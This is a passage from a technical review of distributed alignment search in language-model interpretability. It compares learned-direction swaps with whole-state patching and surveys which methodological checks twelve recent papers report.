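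The most persuasive result here is that swapping a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when the direction was not trained. Summed over sites, swapping along the difference between class averages had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect, so the excess depends on which direction the researcher swaps. Like the class averages in the table, these figures leave out the name-completion tasks, where an input's class does not determine its answer.

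### How a swap can change attention

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. An attention head scores each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. Copying only a suitable direction can raise a token's score a lot, even when copying the whole activation barely changes it.

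If a head gives a token a weight of 0.01, raising the token's score by 4.6 while the other scores stay the same increases its weight to about 0.5. The later position then takes much more information from a token that had almost no weight in both the base and the source runs. As before, patching along a direction between the difference Δ and the gradient of the attention score can raise that score more than patching the whole of Δ does.

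Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by repeating the swaps with every later attention weight frozen at its value from the base run. Freezing the weights removed 58% of the total excess over G but only about 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. For the verb at layer 10, it reduced the effect of DAS from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, the same as the whole-state effect. It made no difference at the last state, because no attention layers come after it.

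The share of the DAS effect that passes through attention depends on the task. Freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect in each model for words such as "ever", which need an earlier negative, and for questions that refer back to a missing phrase. For agreement tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject, it removed 16% to 26%.

The first-order theory is less reliable here. It ranked sites by the size of their excess only moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.62, and DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The finding that DAS exceeds whole-state patching still holds, because it comes from direct measurements of G, which don't depend on the theory.

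### Two published results reconsidered

*CausalGym* averages each method's effect over layers, using its best position in each layer. DAS could therefore beat whole-state patching by finding a better position. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the experiment in six models and compared the two methods at the positions where DAS did best. DAS's lead at those positions was as large as its overall lead, so better positions don't explain it.

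They also found a mistake in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the base and the source. This matters for the 19 of 29 tasks where the two sentences can differ in length. After they corrected it for the five smallest models, the score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching, so the mistake had lowered the simpler method's score but did not explain why DAS scored higher than whole-state patching.

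Arora and colleagues had already shown that the ranking of methods changes after a control for arbitrary outputs. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored higher than a linear probe (10.74 against 3.66) but had lower selectivity, the measure that includes this control (3.34 against 4.24). Tanyel and Ayvaz calculated that DAS was also less selective than whole-state patching on the median task in seven of the nine model sizes.

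Whole-state patching supported the main account Arora and colleagues gave of how Pythia-1b handles "No" at the start of a sentence. Both methods showed the signal moving from "No" to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and finally to the main verb. But DAS still showed a strong effect at "No" in later layers, at 1.1 to 1.4 T, where whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06 T. A reader of the DAS results could easily mistake those later layers for part of the path.

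The sentiment score of 109.8% turned out to be less puzzling. Tigges and colleagues describe copying the direction at the adjective and the verb, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the code behind the score copied it at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state this way therefore scores exactly 100%. Their rerun on the same model gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the average could plausibly be no higher than the whole-state effect. The interval is wide because the experiment had fewer than 30 test prompts and involved choosing the best layer.

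Across seven models, no rerun scored reliably above 100%. Pythia-410m came closest, scoring 198.8% with an interval from 91.9% to 271.0%. Without a correction for the small sample, the interval would lie entirely above 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that they chose their type of interval after seeing one of the three runs on this model, so the result should be treated as unclear.

### Why interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess

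IIA does not measure how strongly the edited network prefers its answer. In the earlier film-review example, copying the whole state raises the log odds from −3 to 2, while a learned direction with an effect of 3 T raises them to 12. Both edits make the model choose "terrible", so IIA counts both as successes. If whole-state patching succeeds on every pair, IIA cannot show that a learned direction has a larger effect, however large the difference.

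IIA can show an excess on inputs that the unedited network gets wrong. Suppose the log odds are −3 on the base and −0.5 on the source, so the model still gives "great" the higher probability on the negative review. Whole-state patching at the last state reproduces that mistake. A direction with an effect of 3 T adds 7.5 and brings the log odds to 4.5, which produces the predicted answer. Because the edit corrects the network's error, IIA rises above the network's own accuracy.

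Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at the last state, each model's median accuracy was 96–100% with cross-entropy DAS and 93–97% with whole-state patching. DAS was significantly more accurate in about half of the cases where its effect exceeded T. A study that reported only IIA would show a modest improvement, but not that the underlying effect was often more than twice as large as the network's.

Accuracies were lower with the squared error, at 86–94%. It brought the average effect close to T but didn't reproduce the right answer on every pair. Researchers therefore need to measure both accuracy and average effect, since a direction can have the right average effect and still fail on individual inputs.

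The sentiment experiment also shows that the two measures can disagree. Tigges and colleagues found that a two-dimensional subspace scored slightly higher on their scale than a single direction (110.4% compared with 109.8%) but changed the preferred answer less often (in 95.5% of cases compared with 100%).

### Concept DAS

Concept DAS, or CDAS, keeps the same kind of swap but changes the loss. Bao and colleagues (2026) developed it because they considered losses that maximise an answer's probability prone to overfitting when used to steer a model. CDAS instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the edited model's probabilities for every possible next token differ from those in the source run, and is zero when they are identical. If the source run gives the right answer a probability of 88%, raising the edited model's probability above 88% increases the loss.

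Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this loss alongside the others. At the last state, CDAS had a median effect between 0.91 and 1.06 T in each model, so it removed most of the typical excess without using T as an explicit target. But individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. Matching all the next-token probabilities as closely as possible doesn't guarantee the right change in the odds between two particular answers.

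CDAS was much less successful inside the network. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. CDAS still produced a significant effect beyond whole-state patching at 3,720 of these sites, though the effect was usually small. Cross-entropy did so at 4,300. This happens because CDAS targets the output of the complete source run. If a site contributes nothing to that output, the edit could match it perfectly only by creating an effect that doesn't normally pass through the site.

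*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* takes another approach, using a counterfactual latent loss that targets natural activations instead of an output. The paper compares the ordinary DAS solution that had the best IIA with the new solution that had the smallest distance from natural activations. This choice slightly favors the new loss, and some of the improvement in distance may come from it.

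### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check that works for a direction or subspace from any method. Because a site may matter only in combination with another, in the first step the researcher measures the effect of patching the whole state at the site alone, and then how much the site adds when patched together with one other phrase in the same layer. The researcher chooses the setup with the largest effect on the training pairs, and its effect on the test pairs is called G*.

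1. Measure G* at the site of the learned subspace and report its uncertainty. At a complete layer or the last state, G* is simply T.
2. Divide the learned effect by G*. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training selected, and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is reliably above zero but G* isn't, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

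In every case, the researcher also repeats the learned swap with attention frozen. The table shows the check applied to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first five rows use the film review, and the last uses a sentence about how someone felt after hearing a doctor use a word.

| Site | Learned effect | G* | Ratio | Share removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 T | 0.50 T | 0.62 | 3% |
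| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 T | 0.54 T | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 T | 0.10 T | 8.5 | 89% |
| Last state | 2.98 T | 1 T | 2.98 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 T | About 0 | Not useful | 88% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 T | About 0 | Not useful | 12% |

DAS has a larger effect at "cherished" than at "sweet", but the check reverses their order. Attention doesn't explain every suspicious effect, since most of the effect in the last row remains when attention is frozen. G* may include an effect that the site has only in combination with another phrase, so a ratio below 1 is not evidence against DAS.

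The check needs no gradients. It takes at most five edited runs for each test pair at a site, plus the runs on training pairs used to select the combination. Tanyel and Ayvaz released OwnEffect, a software library that calculates the measurements and their intervals.

G* can miss part of what a site contributes, because it is measured by patching only the last token of each phrase and at most two phrases at once. If the network stores a variable in three places and any one is enough to produce the answer, patching one or two of them may have no effect. G* would then be zero even though the network uses all three. In these experiments, adding a second phrase usually made little difference, with a median increase of 0.002 T where it helped, but that doesn't rule out effects that appear only when three or more phrases are patched.

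All these measurements come from a single recent preprint. A proof-checking program verified the mathematics but not the experiments. The maps inside the networks use only single directions, and most come from models with at most a billion parameters. None of the models was instruction-trained, so the size of the excess could differ in the chat models that researchers often study.

### When the part should exceed the whole

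Whole-state patching is a good reference when the high-level model predicts the source's own answer, but it can be a bad one when the base and source differ in several variables and the experiment aims to transfer only one. In that case, the directions outside the learned subspace may move the output back toward the base's answer because they correctly carry another variable.

In the conjunction network, copying only the first input from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should give the output for (1, 1), according to the high-level model. This raises the network's output from −1.20 to 0.08, an increase of 1.28. Copying the whole state also changes the second input from 1 to 0, so the output rises by only 0.68. Copying the learned part therefore raises the output by 0.60 more than copying the whole state, as a correct alignment should.

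Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether a similar difference could explain their results. In the number-agreement tasks, some pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". If changing the noun counteracted the change in number, whole-state patching would be too low a reference. With new pairs that changed only the number, cross-entropy DAS still had median effects between 1.20 and 2.14 T. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as an explanation, but plural and singular words may differ in other ways that the pairs can't separate from number.

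The problem is most obvious in RAVEL, where copying the whole activation also changes the attributes that should stay the same. The whole-state baseline in *MIB* is therefore almost certain to fail on pairs that test whether those attributes are preserved. A method that separates attributes has to beat the baseline on these pairs, so a higher score is no reason for suspicion.

Researchers can still make a fair comparison by using pairs that differ only in the target variable. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), copying the first input has the same effect on the conjunction network as copying the whole state. If a learned direction had a larger effect, the second input could not explain the difference.

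## Which checks current papers run

Few researchers who use DAS run all of these checks. The table below compares twelve papers from 2025 and 2026 that use DAS to study a network, to build a benchmark or as a comparison for another method. Three of them are applications from 2026. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether one mechanism handles the same piece of grammar in several languages. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models infer a drug's effects from its name. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS as a baseline in work on phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words.

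The twelve papers are a convenience sample, so the counts apply only to them. The sample leaves out papers whose main aim is to test DAS, because those run unusual checks by design. Ten of the twelve date from 2026. At least two, *MIB* and the paper by Pîslar and colleagues, appeared in peer-reviewed conference proceedings.

### The twelve papers compared

NR (not reported) means that the main description of the DAS experiment doesn't clearly report the check. The researchers may still have run it, and an appendix or the released code may include it, so each count is a minimum. "No" means that the paper makes clear they didn't run it. "Partly" means that they ran it in a related experiment or for only some of the results. Where the floor is "by design", the score without an edit follows from how the researchers built their pairs or metric.

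| Paper | Held-out pairs and split | Rank | Seeds and choice of run | No-intervention floor | Random subspace | Whole-state patching | Untrained network | Control variable | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIB* | Yes, separate test sets | Fixed | NR; best position in each layer | NR | NR | Yes | NR | Yes | NR |
| Pîslar and colleagues | NR | Up to 256 | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | Yes | NR |
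| Pronoun paper | Yes, 80/20 | Learned | NR; best layer | NR | NR | Partly | NR | Yes | NR |
| Mo and colleagues | Yes, new stems | Fixed at 1 | 4 at the best layers, averaged | 0 by design | Partly | Partly | NR | NR | NR |
| Boguraev and colleagues | Yes, 100 new pairs | Fixed at 1 | NR; best layer | 0 by design | NR | NR | NR | Yes | NR |
| Momeni and colleagues | NR | Learned | NR | 0 by design | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
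| Arithmetic study | Yes, 64 new pairs | Learned | 3, best on tuning pairs | 0 by design | NR | Partly | NR | Yes | NR |
| Campos and colleagues | Yes, by problem | 6; sweep NR | NR | NR | Partly | NR | NR | NR | Yes |
| Muratore and Mathis | Yes, benchmark test pairs | Fixed | 3 at one site, mostly 1 elsewhere | Partly | Yes | NR | NR | Yes | NR |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Yes, 1,000 new pairs | Swept | 3; choice NR | 0.5 by design | NR | NR | NR | Yes | NR |
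| Cho and colleagues | No | Swept | 1 | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in one task | NR | NR | NR | NR | Partly | NR | Yes | NR |

The most common check is testing on held-out pairs, which nine of the twelve papers do. Eight include a control variable, which here covers rival hypotheses, arbitrary labels and tests of what a swap should leave unchanged. A researcher can run both checks with the same code and different pairs.

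The count includes different types of split. Mo and colleagues and Campos and colleagues keep related inputs together, while *MIB* uses new names in its name-completion task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* splits its examples 80/20 but doesn't report whether occupations or sentence templates are kept apart. The data has only 60 occupations, so the same ones could easily appear on both sides of the split.

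Two papers sweep the rank, four fix it and three learn it. Two others give a value or an upper limit but don't clearly report a sweep, and one gives no rank. Four papers use several seeds for at least some results. Only the arithmetic study clearly uses separate tuning pairs to choose which run to report.

Comparisons that put the score in context are much rarer. Six papers give no floor, although five others have one by design. One paper directly compares DAS with a matched random subspace, and two more use random subspaces only for steering or probes. Only *MIB* reports whole-state patching alongside DAS on the same pairs, though four papers patch whole states elsewhere.

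Only one paper reports confidence intervals, and none reports running DAS on an untrained network. The compute required can't fully explain why no paper reports the untrained-network check, because a network of the same size needs only one more search per site. Whole-state patching takes even less compute.

### Settings inherited from CausalGym

An earlier benchmark can determine which checks a later paper runs, as in the study of multilingual grammar by Boguraev and colleagues. They examined three constructions in up to fifteen languages: number agreement ("the man near the cabinet is" and "the men near the cabinet are"), the gender of a pronoun, and sentences in which a question word replaces a verb's object. They trained a direction in one language, froze it and measured its effect in another.

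The paper took its rank of one and its training length of 100 steps, each with four pairs, from earlier work including *CausalGym*. It also took from there the control with arbitrary output words and the effect measure, which is the change in odds between two words. The control is one of the paper's strengths. Directions moved the odds in other languages significantly more than they did on arbitrary words or on a different construction. Transfer was also stronger between languages with more similar grammar.

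An effect that transfers from English to Italian is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a high score in one language, because a direction that only raises English "are" over "is" would not be expected to raise Italian "sono" over "è". The researchers report the highest effect over all layers, which overstates the typical result, but they do the same for the controls, so the comparison is still reasonable.

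The missing comparison with whole-state patching matters more here because the odds measure has no upper limit. For some tests, Boguraev and colleagues divide the effect in the new language by the effect in the training language. Suppose whole-state patching would change the log odds by 5 in both English and Italian, and a direction trained on English changes them by 10 in English and 5 in Italian. The direction's transfer score would be only 0.5 because its effect in English is twice that of whole-state patching, even though its effect in Italian matches that of whole-state patching.

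Boguraev and colleagues note that strong effects within a language may have lowered the transfer scores for the question-word construction. Measuring whole-state patching in each language would help distinguish this explanation from a real difference between languages.

They also mention that sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in untrained models, and give this as one reason for using DAS instead. DAS can face the same objection, but an untrained network isn't one of their three controls.

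They say they use rank 1 by convention, but a wider search would also take a lot of compute. The seven languages common to all three constructions, with three positions in most sentences, give about 60 combinations. Searching each of these at all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of their four models, would take almost 1,000 runs. Trying six ranks with three seeds each would raise this to nearly 18,000. Sweeping ranks at only a few of the best sites would be a compromise that needs fewer runs.

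### A control that changes the conclusion

The pronoun paper shows how a control can change what a high IIA means. In its task, the model reads about a technician referred to as "they" and then a customer referred to as "she", and must give the pronoun that refers to the technician. A model would answer "they" if it links the technician to the stated pronoun, "she" if it repeats the most recent pronoun, and "he" if it relies on a stereotype of technicians.

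The researchers used Boundless DAS to look for each of three mechanisms, group binding, recency and stereotype. In Gemma-2-9B, the layer search reached an IIA of 1.00 for both group binding and recency, and 0.90 for stereotype. These scores alone would suggest three separate variables that are all easy to swap.

To test whether the three rotations were separate, the researchers froze them and tested each on three datasets. In each dataset, two mechanisms give the source's answer, so the third should be distinguishable. On the dataset that isolates recency, the recency rotation scored highest in all six models. But on the dataset that isolates group binding, the stereotype rotation scored higher than the group-binding rotation in all six (0.70 versus 0.51 in Gemma-2-9B).

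The researchers conclude from this that group binding and stereotype behave like one overlapping subspace. That seems right, and it's more useful than the original scores. Yet the paper's conclusion still describes three separable subspaces, although its control supports separability only for recency.

A baseline score measured without any intervention would make the scores easier to interpret. In one example, the most recent pronoun is "she" in both the base and the source inputs, so swapping the recency variable should leave "she" as the answer. A model that already repeats the latest pronoun would get this pair right without an intervention. Choosing the best layer using the same pairs that are used for evaluation also biases the layer-search scores upwards.

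Some reported layers are also inconsistent. For OLMo-2-7B, the layer-search table lists layer 14 for group binding, 14 for stereotype and 16 for recency, but the rotations in the transfer test come from layers 8, 6 and 0. This makes it hard to connect the transfer results to the original search.

The amount of computation required directly affected the design. The researchers report using about 150 hours on A100 graphics processors. They searched every second layer and ran DAS on the six smaller models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. For the four larger models, with 27 to 72 billion, they used whole-state patching after judging a full DAS layer search computationally infeasible at 32 billion parameters and above. They chose a layer for those models using 200 examples.

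The paper also uses whole-state patching in every model to fit a mixture of the three mechanisms. It reports that this mixture explains 91–99.5% of model behaviour. This percentage measures how similar the mixture's predicted probabilities for "he", "she" and "they" are to the model's actual ones, not the share of answers the mixture gets right.

This measure can be high even for a very poor explanation. If a model gives the pronouns probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, predicting one third for each gives a similarity of 0.95. A version of the mixture with only group binding scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models. The 91–99.5% would therefore be much easier to judge next to a baseline that always predicts the average probabilities.

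### Drug names and phonemes

Many drug names end in a suffix that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for certain antibiotics. Mo and colleagues attached real suffixes to invented stems, producing names such as "dimicillin", and asked models what each supposed drug was. The possible answers were the definition that matches the suffix, two unrelated definitions, and the option that the drug doesn't exist.

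For DAS, the study paired two invented drugs with the same ending. The model chose the matching definition for one and the "non-existent" option for the other, so a successful swap has to change its answer. At the best layers of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, swapping along one direction produced the source's answer in 45% of cases. The study trained this direction to match the source's probabilities for the four options, which should prevent much of the excess that ordinary cross-entropy rewards.

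Mo and colleagues call this an affix-related direction that controls how much the model relies on the ending. But both drugs in every pair have the same ending, so the direction could represent something more general, such as how familiar a name looks or how readily the model rejects a false question. A useful control would test the same direction on invented animals or cities, again including the option that they don't exist. A strong effect there would favour the more general explanation.

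The study includes a good test of stability, in which the researchers repeated the search at layers 7 to 10 with four seeds and different splits of the invented stems. They then averaged the directions from layer 8, the layer with the best average performance, and used the result for steering, which means pushing the activation along that direction by a chosen amount.

At the strongest setting, steering along the DAS direction changed 84% of answers one way and 76% the other. A random direction had almost no effect, and the difference between average activations changed 30% of answers where the DAS direction changed 76%. These controls show that the learned direction is unusually effective, but not how much of the site's information it carries, because steering can push an activation much further than a swap would. Whole-state patching on the 45% pairs would measure that.

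The researchers did patch whole states in another experiment, restoring a real ending to a completely invented name. Patching at the drug name had the strongest effects in layers 6 to 8, close to the best DAS layers. This is decent evidence about where the model processes the name, but it doesn't settle which variable the DAS direction represents.

In the phoneme study, the usual concern about DAS is reversed. Momeni and colleagues want to show that another account works better, so a poor DAS search would make their result look stronger. They studied a small recurrent network that reads a word one phoneme at a time into a 256-dimensional state and then repeats it, which requires the network to store both the phonemes and their order.

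Their preferred account is that a phoneme's identity sets the direction of its contribution to the state, while its position sets the size and rotates the direction. They tested this by adding a vector that should replace one phoneme with another. This account outperformed the DAS baseline, which assumes that each position has its own subspace and copies the new phoneme from a source sequence. They report DAS with k = 1 and k = 2, where k is the number of neighbouring positions each variable covers, not the rank.

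The source sequences could put DAS at a disadvantage. They match the target word at the positions the edit covers, but their other phonemes are random, so many won't resemble English words. The network repeats invented words with 97.25% accuracy when they follow English sound patterns, and edits failed more often when the resulting word would break those patterns. Reporting how accurately the network repeats the source sequences would show whether DAS was copying states from sequences the network processes well.

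### What MIB requires

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, is the closest thing in the sample to a common testing standard. Its track for causal variables covers name completion, two-digit addition, two multiple-choice tasks and the RAVEL attributes. For each task, it specifies the high-level model and the input pairs, and keeps only examples that the language model answers correctly before any edit.

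The benchmark provides training, validation and public test data, and keeps private test sets for submissions. The simple multiple-choice task has 110 training questions and 50 in each test set, while the science task has 2,251 and 1,188. In name completion, the four splits share no names, objects, places or sentence templates, so scoring well on the private set requires more than memorising words from the other splits.

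Each task uses several kinds of base and source pairs. In multiple choice, the source may put the correct answer in another position, use different letters for the options, or do both. When both change, copying the position should give a different answer from copying the letter. For RAVEL, half of the sources are questions about another attribute, and half are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city. The Wikipedia sources are harder because they don't resemble the base question.

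The addition task shows why it matters to use different kinds of pairs. In one example, the base is 17 + 75 = 92 and the source is 11 + 71 = 82. Only the base carries a 1 into the tens column, so replacing its carry with the source's should change 92 to 82. But 82 is also the source's own answer, so copying the tens digit or the whole answer would also pass the test.

DAS seemed to find the carry variable in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B when tested on pairs where only the carry differs, but it failed completely on random pairs. The researchers conclude that DAS had probably found the tens digit instead. The benchmark averages the two kinds of pair equally, so a middling score can hide success on one and failure on the other.

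*MIB* compares DAS with whole-state patching and with methods that choose individual neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. The table gives each method's mean IIA across the layers of Gemma-2-2B as a percentage, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable | Whole-state patching | Selected neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice, answer letter | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 95 (97) |
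| Simple multiple choice, position of answer | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 77 (93) |
| Science questions, answer letter | 63 (100) | 82 (99) | 88 (94) |
| Science questions, position of answer | 43 (74) | 63 (80) | 76 (88) |
| Two-digit addition, carry | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 31 (35) |
| RAVEL, continent | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) |
| RAVEL, country | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) |
| RAVEL, language | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 62 (70) |

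DAS does best on most of the benchmark's averages, but the headline finding that it consistently does best has exceptions. Selected neurons have a slightly better average on the carry, and whole-state patching beats DAS at the best layer for both answer letters. The whole-state result is unavoidable because copying the final state at the last token always copies the source's answer.

The high DAS average for the answer letter also needs some caution, because one of the two positions tested is the correct option's own letter, where the information is present from the first layer. The average mainly shows that DAS can separate the letter from other information at many layers. It isn't evidence that the model works out the answer at each layer.

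The benchmark fixes the rank of its DAS baselines at 16 dimensions for the carry and the position of the answer, half the activation's dimensions for the answer letter, and an eighth for the RAVEL attributes. In Gemma-2-2B, half is 1,152 dimensions, and choosing a subspace of that size involves about 1.3 million free parameters. The search on the simple multiple-choice task used only about 300 training examples. Its good test scores show that it didn't merely memorise those examples, but a much smaller subspace might have worked just as well.

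To submit a method, researchers provide an invertible function that transforms the activations, together with its inverse and the token positions where it applies. The organisers then run the swaps on the private data and average IIA over the different kinds of pair. The public leaderboard also combines results across layers and positions.

The *MIB* submission rules for the causal-variable track don't require a rank sweep, several seeds or confidence intervals. They also don't require scores with no edit, with a random subspace or on an untrained network. *MIB*'s other track, on finding the connections that matter to a task, includes random selections as a sanity check, averaged over three seeds. The causal-variable track has no equivalent, so the random scores from Muratore and Mathis are a useful addition.

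An untrained-network test is especially important for *MIB* because submissions can use non-linear functions. The paper expresses the hope that more complex functions will do better on the carry. But a private test set may not reveal when a function does the computation itself, as Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did on untrained networks. The lack of an untrained-network test matters less for a ranking of methods that all use rotations.

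### Proposed rules and current practice

Some researchers who test DAS itself have proposed stricter rules than *MIB*'s. Tanyel and Ayvaz's three-step check starts by measuring whole-state patching at the site of the learned subspace. Among the twelve papers, only *MIB* clearly makes this comparison on the same pairs. The pronoun, drug-name and arithmetic studies already have code for patching whole states, so they could add the comparison with little extra work.

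*MIB* also doesn't require the measurements of unnatural states that Grant and colleagues recommend, and neither the pronoun paper nor the drug-name study reports such measurements for DAS. Boguraev and colleagues come closer to following the advice to test edits in varied contexts. They try each direction in other languages, but they use similar sentence templates throughout.

A single rule about whole-state patching wouldn't suit every experiment. In the phoneme study, the source matches the target only at the positions being edited. Copying the whole state would make the network repeat the source, including its unrelated phonemes, so the output would almost never match the target. For whole-state patching to be a fair reference there, the sources would have to differ from the base only in the phoneme under test.
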